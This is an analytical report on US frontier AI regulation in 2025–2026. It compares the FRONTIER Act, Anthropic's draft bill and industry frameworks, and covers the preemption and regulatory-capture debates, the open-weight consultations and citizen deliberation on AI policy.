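Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released their own 269-page draft on June 4. They divided it into eleven bills because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). On July 23, they introduced the part on the most powerful models as the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

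The Act would require frontier developers to submit to review by federally licensed private bodies called "independent verification organizations", but it would not license the models themselves. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could also issue emergency orders against a developer if a catastrophe were imminent.

Anthropic confirmed on October 16 that it was circulating a draft bill under which only a federal judge could stop a model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department, which could then go to a judge. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* notes that no other federal agency could suspend a model on its own authority.

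| | OpenAI framework (June) | Anthropic framework (June) | FRONTIER Act (July) | Anthropic draft bill (October) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duties | "Most capable" models, with no figure | 10^25 operations, plus high revenue or research spending | 10^26 operations | Frontier models and their developers |
| Who tests | CAISI, plus yearly private audits | An agency or independent evaluators | Licensed private verifiers | Registered private evaluators |
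| Who can stop a model | Only the developer | The government | The Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency | A federal judge, if Commerce asks |
| What happens to state law | Federal law replaces it on frontier safety | States keep it unless federal law is at least as strong as the framework | States may add no new duties on risk transparency, audits or incident reports | Federal law replaces it on much the same subjects |

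The thresholds would cover different companies. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and $300 million in research spending could train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and fall outside Anthropic's framework, but the FRONTIER Act would cover it. A large company whose model took 5 × 10^25 operations would be covered by Anthropic's framework but not by the Act.

CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Anthropic told Reuters its draft bill represented the June framework. Critics disagreed, and thezvi's post *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* includes several of their replies. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law on frontier AI, pointed out that Anthropic had promised in June to oppose preemption unless the federal law was at least as strong as its framework. He thought the draft did not meet that standard.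 The lawyer Nathan Calvin objected that judges would have to weigh the harm a suspension would do to the developer, and that states would lose their own powers to stop a model.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI gave the strongest partial defence of the bill. He called it weaker than the FRONTIER Act because it gave regulators almost no power to write detailed rules and made an emergency shutdown harder, but he noted that a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse those two powers. He also preferred Anthropic's provisions on auditors' access to information. His main complaint about the audits was that evaluators would not need a licence, so they might compete for customers by offering the cheapest and least demanding inspections.

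Neither bill is close to becoming law. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a rewrite by Trahan that Obernolte had not signed on to by December 1, and which she may advance without him. Her version adds audits and disclosure for recursive self-improvement. Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce the Act in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers.

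In early November, Anthropic's bill was still an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Amodei's principles of November 30 go further than the draft. The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* mentions a rival Senate draft by Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

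### What the clauses are for

Anthropic's insistence on a judge makes more sense given what happened to the company in 2026. The Pentagon banned it in February. On June 12, two days after Anthropic published its framework, American export controls forced it to suspend access to its two most advanced models. It restored access on July 1. Anthropic had asked for safeguards against misuse of the blocking power before the suspension, which may therefore have strengthened a fear the company already had.

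A negotiator could treat that fear as an interest and look for another way to address it. The table lists the interests behind other clauses, inferred from the texts and the parties' arguments, along with other ways to address them.

| Clause | Likely interest | Another measure that might serve it |
|---|---|---|
| Only a judge can suspend a model | Protection from arbitrary officials | A short suspension with an immediate right of appeal |
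| A developer may release if the test is late | Speed | One short extension, then release |
| The rules apply only above set levels of revenue or spending | Protection of small firms | Public funding for small firms' tests |
| Every frontier developer undergoes audits | Public safety, and a floor under competitors | Tests by government staff |
| One federal rule replaces state rules | Fewer conflicting duties | Common definitions and reporting forms |

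The idea of a minimum standard for all competitors goes back to Amodei's 2025 argument for transparency. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already disclosed their safety policies voluntarily, but he thought their commercial incentive to do so might change as models became more powerful. A law would stop a company from gaining an advantage by disclosing less than its rivals.

### Why preemption divides the parties more than testing

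Many people support outside scrutiny of AI even though they disagree about federal power. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, said in September that large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and third-party audits. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes the same pattern at a panel on December 1, where a Republican state legislator, the head of a technology trade group and a privacy advocate agreed that AI needed more oversight but split over whether federal law should override state law.

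Opposition to preemption crosses party lines. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. After Obernolte and Trahan proposed a three-year freeze in their June draft, the trade union federation AFL-CIO said it would applaud serious regulation of dangerous AI but would not accept any limit on the states, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. The conservative Republican Chip Roy called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states also signed a letter against the freeze.

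The Trump administration is the main exception to the agreement on oversight. It opposed a Utah bill by the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia, who wanted large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had passed a House committee unanimously but died in the state Senate after the White House sent a letter. The administration has also tried to restrain states without an act of Congress. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replies that a president cannot abolish state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

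Technology companies want preemption mainly to avoid conflicting rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), their trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the group relied on its own assumptions about adoption and productivity, and that about $561 billion of the total is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Savings from simpler compliance can therefore account for at most a small part of it.

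The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause would not resolve many of the conflicts that the industry complains about. At the December panel, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, gave the example of states that require websites to check users' ages but restrict the personal data needed to do so. The Act would preserve state protections for minors and state rules for companies that use AI rather than develop it. The clause would therefore help companies troubled by state rules on frontier safety much more than those troubled by the conflicts Schruers described.

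On November 19 Trahan offered a compromise called floor preemption, under which federal law would override only state laws that protect people less than it does. This meets the states' main objection but gives companies much less than they wanted. Stricter state rules would remain, and removing the weaker ones would help developers little, because a developer that obeys a strict federal rule usually satisfies them already. This may be why Obernolte has not joined her.

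A federal floor could also lead to lawsuits about which law is stricter. Suppose federal law requires reports of major incidents within three days, and a state requires reports of a wider range of incidents within fifteen days. Each law is stricter in one respect, so Congress would have to say whether courts should compare the laws as a whole or one provision at a time.

Much of the dispute over preemption is about how strong the federal law would be. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, would accept a common standard if Congress matched the strongest state protections, and Anthropic set a similar condition in June. Khan also raises the problem of timing. Congress can cancel state laws in a day, but CAISI's tests for loss of control and recursive self-improvement do not exist yet. Four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, officials had still not settled which incidents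 companies must report. Congress could avoid such a gap by keeping state laws in force until the federal tests are ready.

This conditional trade could win over EPIC and Anthropic, but some opponents would still reject it. The AFL-CIO objects to any limit on the states, and Fiefia says that three years is "a lifetime in AI".

### The regulatory-capture argument

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the rules that should restrain it. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. Yann LeCun had made a similar accusation two years earlier, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, which published its models' weights. He warned that a campaign by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind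 and Anthropic would leave a few companies in control of AI.

Their case depends on five premises:

1. Leading developers exaggerate the dangers of AI, which persuades legislators to regulate it.
2. Audits, lawyers and safety reports cost every company a similar amount, so they weigh most heavily on small ones.
3. Leading developers know the most about AI, so they shape the standards and the tests.
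4. The resulting rules keep out start-ups and developers of open models.
5. Leading developers ask for regulation because they want this result.

The first premise has become harder to defend since AI agents attacked real companies in 2026, though those attacks do not prove the most extreme warnings. The second is sound in general. A compliance cost of $10 million a year would be 20 percent of revenue for a company earning $50 million and 0.1 percent for one earning $10 billion.

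Defenders of regulation reply that thresholds exempt small firms. Under Anthropic's framework, the same $10 million would be at most 2 percent of revenue for a company covered because of its revenue. Khan accepts that narrow rules burden small firms less, but compares audits and tests to a tollbooth at the point where a start-up becomes a frontier developer. OpenAI's framework does not specify when these requirements would begin to apply or who would pay for them.

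Fines can favour large firms too. The FRONTIER Act's maximum fine of $1 million per violation per day comes to $365 million for a single violation lasting a year. That is 73 percent of annual revenue for a company earning $500 million, but less than 1 percent for one earning $50 billion. Anthropic's June framework would instead tie fines to global revenue, which is harder on the largest developers.

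The third premise is the strongest. OpenAI wants CAISI to work with developers on its methods for measuring recursive self-improvement, using measurements that the developers supply. Khan argues that an apparently neutral law would then rest on the industry's own definition of danger. The usual answer is independent assessors, but developers would often choose and pay them. The FRONTIER Act would require assessors to be licensed and Congress's auditors to report every year on the assessors' independence. Khan adds that because there are only about five frontier developers, the government could do the assessments itself, which might be faster and would avoid the conflict of interest.

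The fourth premise does not hold for every clause. Khan points out that OpenAI's duty to report incidents works only if a developer can observe its model in use. The developer of an open model cannot observe it once others have copied it, so the duty would in practice exempt open models. A power to reverse a release would be a greater threat to open models, because no developer can retrieve all the copies.

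A third common reply is that federal law could set only minimum requirements, so that states could strengthen a rule the industry had weakened. This answers Khan's worry that companies will write rules too weak to restrain them, but Sacks thinks the rules will be too heavy for start-ups and would see stricter state laws as making the problem worse. People who complain of regulatory capture may therefore want opposite remedies.

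The fifth premise concerns motive, and the other four could be true without it. A company might sincerely support a rule that crushes its rivals, or selfishly support one that protects the public. To judge a law's effect, researchers could compare how many new companies train frontier models before and after it comes into force, check whether developers keep training runs just below the threshold, and measure compliance costs as a share of revenue. California's law is already in force, so some of this work could start now.

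Showing motive requires different evidence, such as internal documents or a company's position on measures that would help its smaller rivals at its own expense. Anthropic's support for fines based on revenue counts slightly in its favour, while its attempt to override state law counts against it. The capture theory also explains Altman's change of position poorly. If OpenAI had wanted licensing to keep out competitors, it would have had more reason to want it in 2025, when it had more competitors, but by then Altman opposed prior approval. A simpler commercial explanation is that OpenAI wanted fewer constraints on itself.

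### The White House Accord

The administration preferred voluntary arrangements throughout. Frontier developers had made safety commitments to the White House in 2023 and later let CAISI test some of their models. In early June 2026, Trump signed an executive order providing for voluntary government review of models before release. Amodei welcomed it as a small step towards a larger government role, but wanted testing to be compulsory.

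On September 29, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the White House unveiled another executive order the same day, and that Vice President Vance praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

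The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Meta and Nvidia publish open-weight models, so the accord includes companies from both sides of the argument about capture. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. No state government, trade union or safety group signed either, so the accord does not include the people most opposed to preemption.

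The parties also lost nothing by leaving out preemption, because a voluntary accord cannot override state law. The omission probably made agreement easier, but they also left out most of what the June proposals were about. Under the accord, companies hire their own auditors, no official gains the power to block a model, and nobody can enforce the promises in court. A record of voluntary audits might also help the companies if they later want to persuade Congress to pass a lighter law.

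On December 3, more than two months after the six companies signed the AI accord, officials met them to set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists these from a White House statement. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will keep its models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies will also "aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by that date, a weaker promise than the others.

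## The demand for open release and two federal consultations

Open-weight developers have more to lose than other developers from a law that lets the government block or reverse a release. The US government has twice invited written comments relevant to this issue. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, consulted on open weights alone. In 2025 the White House asked for comments on a general plan for AI, and several companies used their responses to defend or attack open release.

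### How a written consultation shapes the answers

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to consult the public on "dual-use foundation models" whose weights are widely available. The order defined these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could do well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Staff at the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) first heard from non-profits at a listening session, according to Open Source Initiative's *OSI’s responds to NTIA on widely available AI models* (2024), and published a formal request for comment on February 26, 2024.

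The request, published in the Federal Register as *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), contained nine main questions, most in several parts. They covered the meaning of "open", the risks and benefits of open weights, technical safeguards, business effects, possible rules and, lastly, anything else NTIA should consider.

An agency influences the answers it receives by choosing the questions and the scope. NTIA's second question was how the risks of publishing weights compare with the risks of keeping them private, so a commenter who thought both kinds of model too dangerous had to dispute the question's framing. The study also excluded models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and NTIA later conceded that many capable open models are smaller than that.

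Respondents chose themselves, and they had only until March 27 to respond. Richards (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, complained that this was too little time. If one of the country's largest business lobbies was short of time, small charities and university laboratories probably were too.

NTIA also made the comments public and told people to leave out confidential information, so a company could not tell it privately which restriction it could accept, as it might tell a mediator. Commenters could skip questions too. Meta answered all nine in order, while OpenAI wrote an essay about its own past releases. The comments gave reasons, which the ratings in the European Commission's white-paper consultation mostly lacked, but NTIA could not compare them question by question.

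NTIA (2024) counted 332 comments, while the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, reports 362. Its *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC* summarizes 31 of them, none of which is described as calling for a ban on open release. The software company Databricks wanted open weights allowed even at the frontier. The Future Society, a think tank, came closest to asking for limits, with risk categories and thresholds. But the Open Source Initiative campaigns for openness, and its list omits groups that wanted restrictions. For example, the Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) asked the government to keep the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available.

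### Five reasons to keep weights open

Commenters who opposed restrictions had at least five different interests, one of which was research access. People who have a model's weights can examine its internal workings and modify it, which they cannot do through a chat window. EleutherAI, a non-profit that builds open models, added that openness about training data helps people find signs that a model is unsafe for a particular use.

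Another argument for open release is competition, because start-ups can adapt models they could not afford to train. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which backs such companies, warned NTIA about AI developers who exaggerate the risks of open models to escape competition. This warning was an early version of the capture argument.

Independence from suppliers is a separate concern. A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers keeps patient data on site, and no supplier can withdraw the model. Competition among closed developers would give the hospital a choice of prices but not this control. The Open Technology Institute (2024), part of the think tank New America, worried that closed models would extend the power of a few leading companies.

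Meta (2024) most emphasized national influence. It argued that developers around the world will build on whichever open models are available, and that if the United States restricted its own, other countries would supply models that might not reflect American values. This argument suited its audience, the Commerce Department, so the emphasis is weak evidence of how much national influence mattered to Meta.

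Companies say less about their own commercial strategy. OpenAI (2024) was more direct about other companies' motives, listing brand, recruitment and attracting outside developers among their reasons for publishing weights. Meta did admit that publishing a model might not make business sense "at first, or even at all", given the cost of training. It had also withheld some systems, including one that reconstructs images from brain activity. Meta was therefore asking to decide for itself whether to release a model, rather than asking for powerful models to be open.

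### Three reasons to restrict release

The first objection to open release is that nobody can undo it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of catastrophe from superhuman AI, accepted that the models of 2024 probably could not cause one. But its *Response to NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024) argues that developers have no reliable way to predict a model's abilities before training it, or to rule out unexpected ones afterwards. A developer that discovers a danger a month after release can switch off access only if it has kept the model closed.

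Users can also remove an open model's safeguards. People get around the safeguards of closed models too, but the developer can watch for this and respond. OpenAI said it and Microsoft had found and disrupted hackers who were using its models while working for foreign states. With open weights, the hackers could have run the models on their own machines without OpenAI knowing.

The concern that adversaries will use open models overlaps with this objection but would remain even if the objection were resolved. A safeguard that no user could remove would stop a criminal from getting help with a weapon, but a hostile army could still use the model for logistics or translation, which no safeguard forbids. NTIA concluded that researchers understood little about how well different safeguards work, so whether anyone can build a durable one is a good subject for joint fact-finding. The answer might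 change the minds of people worried about criminals, but probably not of those worried about rival states.

Meta replied that closed models give an "illusion of security" because their weights can leak or be stolen. MIRI (2024) also pointed to leaks, including that of Meta's LLaMA-1. But open release gives everyone the weights, which a thief might keep private, so the possibility of theft is a better argument for stronger security than for publishing them.

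OpenAI took a position between these two. It wanted developers to check models costing hundreds of millions of dollars or more for catastrophic risk, whether open or closed, but wanted cheaper models to be exempt. A $1 million assessment would add 0.2 percent to the cost of a $500 million model but 20 percent to the cost of a $5 million model. For open models, OpenAI thought the tests should cover modifications that a malicious user could feasibly make.

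### What partial release could achieve

The AI Policy and Governance Working Group (2024), a group of academics and other specialists, urged NTIA to consider the many options between fully open and fully closed. One is staged release, in which a developer publishes a model in steps and looks for harm after each one. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019 and released the full weights after seeing no significant misuse. Another is researcher access, which gives the weights only to approved people. A third is a capability threshold, which lets developers publish models below a stated level of danger.

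The table shows how far each of these would serve the interests on both sides.

| Interest | Staged release | Researcher access | Capability threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research access | Yes, after a delay | Yes, for approved researchers | Yes, below the threshold |
| Competition | Yes, after a delay | No | Yes, below the threshold |
| Independence from suppliers | Only once the weights are public | No | Yes, below the threshold |
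| National influence | Less if a foreign rival releases first | Very little | Less if foreign rivals publish stronger models |
| Commercial strategy | Mostly | Very little | Depends on how strong a model the strategy needs |
| Avoiding irreversible mistakes | Partly, because early stages give a warning | Yes, unless the weights leak | Yes, if tests catch the danger |
| Keeping safeguards in place | No, once the weights are public | Only if researchers are careful | Yes, above the threshold |
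| Denying models to adversaries | Only for a time | Yes, unless the weights leak | Only for domestic models above the threshold |

Researcher access serves academics who want to study models well, but it offers almost nothing to a start-up or a hospital. It also carries some of the risk of full release because models can leak, as LLaMA-1 did after Meta shared it with approved researchers. Staged release gives everyone time before full release. OpenAI suggested using that time to give infrastructure operators early access, so they could fix weaknesses before attackers had the same model.

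A threshold serves the most interests, because many businesses do not need a frontier model. It would not satisfy Databricks, which wanted even frontier weights to be open, or MIRI, which doubts that tests can show whether a model is above the threshold.

### How NTIA reached its recommendation

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), published on July 30, rests on the idea of marginal risk. Stanford HAI (2024), commenting with researchers from Princeton, had defined this as the risk that open models add to that of closed models or older technologies such as search engines. NTIA reported that commenters generally agreed with the approach. It counted a risk only if it met three conditions:

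1. The risk is different when the weights are open than when they are closed.
2. It is greater than the risk from other technologies and from AI models outside the definition.
3. It comes from future releases, over and above the models already published.

The test prevents officials from restricting open models for dangers that exist anyway, but its third condition can let risk build up over successive releases. Suppose officials would restrict a model only if it raised the yearly chance of a serious attack at least two percentage points above its level with the models already available. Five successive releases that each added 1.5 points would all pass, though together they would add 7.5. NTIA warned that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to publish another, but its three conditions provide no way to count the accumulated risk.

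NTIA found that no model then available, open or closed, gave people more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than they could get from the internet. Existing models also provided little evidence about future ones. NTIA therefore concluded that the evidence did not justify restrictions but did not rule out a need for them later.

NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* set out three options: restrict open weights, monitor them and prepare to respond, or accept and promote openness. NTIA chose monitoring, under which the government would collect evidence (through compulsory audits if appropriate), compare it with agreed warning signs, and restrict access or take other measures if the risk grew.

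Axios (2024) named start-ups, Meta and IBM as the winners, and Google and OpenAI as the losers. Those labels fit the companies' market positions better than their comments, since OpenAI had not asked for limits on open weights as such. The Center for AI Policy lost more, because it had asked for better monitoring and a block on high-risk releases, but got a recommendation only for monitoring, with a block left as a possibility.

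The conditional recommendation suited a divided public record, but it reconciled the positions only in the weakest sense. Its value depended on monitoring, and NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to watch for many of the risks or respond to them. NTIA also accepted that proof of danger might appear only after a dangerous model was public. Six months later, President Trump revoked the order that had commissioned the report.

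### Ten thousand comments on the AI Action Plan

In January 2025 Trump ordered officials to write an action plan for removing barriers to American leadership in AI. The White House science office took comments from February 6 to March 15 and published 10,068 of them in April, about thirty times as many as NTIA had received.

For *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard Kennedy School working paper, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) read 45 of the responses closely, 31 of them from technology companies, venture capital firms and industry associations. They then used a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, to sort all the responses by type of respondent and assign each one up to two of six "worldviews". Carvão is a former IBM executive who now invests in start-ups.

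| Worldview | Main concern | Examples from the close reading |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerationist | Fast development with few rules | OpenAI, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz |
| Responsible AI advocate | Fairness, documentation, voluntary standards | Microsoft, IBM, Workday |
| Open AI innovator | Open models and shared data | Meta, IBM, Cloudflare |
| Safety advocate | Long-term and catastrophic risk | Anthropic, Intel |
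| Public interest AI | Rights, equality and redress | Electronic Frontier Foundation |
| National security hawk | AI as a strategic asset | Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft |

Carvão and colleagues conclude that the private sector is "far from monolithic". Its members agreed that the United States should lead in AI, and large companies and investors both wanted federal law to replace state rules. But members disagreed about how much oversight to accept. Venture capital firms opposed most compliance duties, Microsoft and IBM wanted voluntary standards to build public trust, and Anthropic wanted mandatory tests for national-security risks.

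The companies also disagreed about open weights. Meta opposed export controls on them, and the internet company Cloudflare wanted the government to allow their free transfer worldwide. Anthropic asked for export restrictions on certain model weights. OpenAI called the choice between open and closed a false one and wanted both. Carvão and colleagues group Amazon with Anthropic, but the sentence they quote from Amazon is about cyber defence and does not mention openness.

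Meta and Anthropic took opposite positions, though both appealed to the same interest, American security. They probably disagree mainly about whether the United States gains more from foreigners building on its models than it loses from adversaries using them. Meta also has a commercial reason to argue that it does, and Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, has one to argue that it doesn't.

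The close reading supports these findings better than the automated coding does. In a trial, Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo agreed on respondent type about 99 percent of the time and on worldview about 85 percent. But two language models can make the same mistake, and the researchers do not report a comparison with a sample coded by people. They later refined their instructions to Gemini but do not give an agreement rate for the final version.

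Two of the categories in those instructions also overlap. The instructions have the model label a comment a national security hawk if it stresses American leadership in international competition, but they list "compete with China" as a typical accelerationist phrase. Any lobbyist would have reason to mention American leadership when commenting on a plan to secure it. The number of hawks therefore depends partly on how the government framed the plan and on the researchers' labeling rules.

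### What the study can say about citizens

The analysis does not show how citizens' views differed from companies'. The researchers discarded 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or vague, which left 9,583. Of these, 16 came from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and their investors, and 9,318 (97 percent) from "civil society", a category that combines individuals with universities, campaigners, trade associations and non-technology companies such as JPMorgan Chase and PepsiCo. The researchers had Gemini record whether each comment came from an individual or an institution, and they published the data, so someone could still make the comparison.

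The best indication of public feeling comes from 463 civil-society comments that fitted only one worldview. The commenters were deeply hostile to the direction of AI development. Many described training models on copyrighted work as theft, and some wanted development to stop. Open and closed models can both be trained on copyrighted work, so neither side of the dispute over weights does much to address these objections.

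Even this picture probably understates the opposition. One of the discarded comments called AI "a huckster scam" that had no place in America's future, which is a clear position, though not a detailed proposal. The researchers describe the collection as a "representative snapshot of America's opinions", but people who write to the White House about AI are not a random sample, so the polls are a much better guide to how many Americans hold a view.

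The final plan, published in July 2025, encouraged open-weight models and left each developer to decide whether to release its models openly. Meta and IBM got much of what they wanted, but their comments may not have been the reason, because Trump had set the aim of removing barriers before the consultation began.

### The dispute in 2026

Meta's commitment to openness became less certain that month. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. The company has since released both closed and open-weight models. This is consistent with its 2024 comment, in which it reserved the right to choose, and suggests that Meta values that choice more than openness.

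Meta still campaigns against restrictions. On July 24, 2026, it signed the letter "Open Weights and American AI Leadership" with Nvidia, Microsoft and others. The letter argues that open models should follow the path of open-source software, and that governments should punish specific misuse instead of imposing broad limits, according to The National CIO Review's *25 Tech Companies Urge U.S. Policymakers Not to Restrict Open-Weight AI Models*. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, although most of their models are closed. Anthropic had not signed by July 27.

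Google and OpenAI gave up little by signing, since a company can oppose limits on open models and keep its own best models closed. The wording also made the letter easier to sign, because TechRadar quotes it as objecting to "premature restrictions", and a company can share that objection while expecting to support restrictions later. Punishing misuse would leave some of the other side's interests unmet. The threat of prosecution may deter a fraudster, but it would do little to deter a foreign intelligence service, and prosecution after a biological attack comes too late.

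American officials have also weighed restrictions on Chinese open models. SiliconANGLE reports that in 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese laboratories on a trade blacklist, which would have required American companies to get a licence to use their models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has since said the White House could impose sanctions on Chinese laboratories that publish frontier models. Such measures could help American open-weight developers by removing competitors, but they would hurt American start-ups that build on the Chinese models. They also could not retrieve the copies people already have.

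Openly released Chinese models weaken the case for restricting the release of American ones. If an equally capable Chinese model is available to everyone, an American ban doesn't keep that level of capability from anyone, though it could still matter for models stronger than any China has released.

The gap between open and closed models also determines how much warning the government gets, because a dangerous ability will usually appear in a closed model first. Commenters in 2024 disagreed about the gap. MIRI estimated it at about two years, based on the 21 months between GPT-3.5 and a comparable open model from the French company Mistral. Writing for the Center for a New American Security in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, Withers (2024) thought that rising costs and secrecy might widen the gap. Hugging Face (2024) observed that a comparable open model had followed every recent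 prominent closed one.

Epoch AI's more recent estimate of the gap is about four months, which makes NTIA's plan to monitor and then act much harder to carry out. If the government needed a year to confirm a danger and write a rule, it would finish nine months before the first comparable open model under a 21-month gap, but eight months after it under a four-month gap.

Officials could save time by writing the rule in advance and having it take effect when a closed model passes a stated test. But the rule would still depend on tests that MIRI does not trust, and it would not bind a laboratory in China.

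## Public deliberation on AI risk

The people who commented on the AI Action Plan were self-selected and did not have to hear other views before writing. In public deliberation, organisers instead pick ordinary people by lot, give them balanced information, have them argue in small groups with a facilitator, and only then ask for their conclusions. The aim is to learn what the public would want if it had studied the subject. Few people have much reason to study it unprompted because, as the economist Anthony Downs pointed out in 1957, one citizen's opinion is very unlikely to change a policy.

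In Deliberative Polls, a format that the political scientist James Fishkin devised, participants answer the same questions before and after a discussion, and researchers measure how their answers change. Citizens' assemblies, panels and juries usually write joint recommendations instead.

### Choosing people by lot

Organisers usually select participants in two steps. They invite a random sample of the population, then hold a lottery among those who accept (*From Clicks to Consensus*, 2026). For an assembly at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, the Swiss statistical office supplied 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland, and the people at those addresses received a survey about AI and an invitation to volunteer (EPFL AI Center, *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

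| | Answered the survey | Volunteered | Took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 734 | 177 | 40 |
| University-level education (%) | 44.0 | 49.2 | 37.5 |
| At 8 to 10 on a left-right scale of 0 to 10 (%) | 11.2 | 6.8 | 8.1 |
| From the canton of Vaud (%) | 17.3 | 26.6 | 22.5 |

The volunteers were better educated and less right-wing than the other respondents. The organisers therefore weighted the lottery to give people from over-represented groups a smaller chance of selection. About 87 volunteers had a university-level education, and 15 of them (17 percent) took part, compared with 25 of the other 90 (28 percent).

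Weighting cannot correct for everything that leads someone to spend two weekends discussing AI. Only about 2.5 percent of the people invited volunteered. The organisers tried to balance the group by canton, sex, age, education and politics, but not by attitude to AI, even though they had asked about it in their survey. If people who fear AI were more likely to volunteer, they were probably overrepresented in the assembly. Future organisers could add attitude to AI to their selection criteria.

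### Measuring a change of mind

Participants need balanced information, because organisers who invite only one side's experts can largely decide the result. Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI* describes a Deliberative Poll on chatbots that Fishkin's team ran for Meta. The 1,545 participants, from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, considered arguments for and against each proposal and questioned panels of competing experts.

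People surveyed before and after a deliberation may change their minds because of the news as well as the discussion. A control group that answers the same questions without deliberating makes it possible to separate the two effects. If support for a rule rises from 55 to 65 percent among participants and from 55 to 58 percent in the control group, the exercise accounts for about 7 of the 10 points.

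Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll of this kind on regulating algorithms that make decisions about work, healthcare and housing. The poll had 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. These samples are only large enough to detect big shifts. If researchers compared only the final answers, chance could explain a gap of up to about 9 points between the national groups and about 18 points between the Colorado groups. Comparing each person's answers on the first and second questionnaires gives a more precise estimate.

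Totals can also hide how individuals changed their minds. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) makes this point about the spread of opinion, which can change by the same amount whether people harden their existing views or swap positions. The same is true of a vote. Suppose ten people start out split five to five on a licensing law, and seven support it at the end. Two opponents may have become supporters, perhaps just to fit in. Or four opponents may have become supporters while two supporters became opponents, which suggests that people on both sides were responding to arguments. Organisers can tell these cases apart only if they track each person's view.

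### What citizens concluded about AI risk

In November 2023 the British government held its AI Safety Summit, mostly for governments, companies and experts. Connected by Data, a group that campaigns for the public to have a say over data and AI, ran a People's Panel on AI alongside it, with eleven people chosen by lot from across England. Over four days they followed webcasts from the summit, went to fringe events and questioned experts who had taken part. They also attended a "Hopes and Fears Lab", where members of the public and AI experts talk informally about the future.

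Connected by Data's *Involving the public in AI policymaking* (2024) says that the Panel ended the week with seven recommendations. The first one listed in Davies's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (2023) was a global governing body for AI in which citizens would take part. The Panel had no formal role in the summit, so no government had to reply. Because it had only eleven members, the Panel is weak evidence of how many people in England would agree with it, but better evidence that people new to AI can quickly reach a view on how to govern it.

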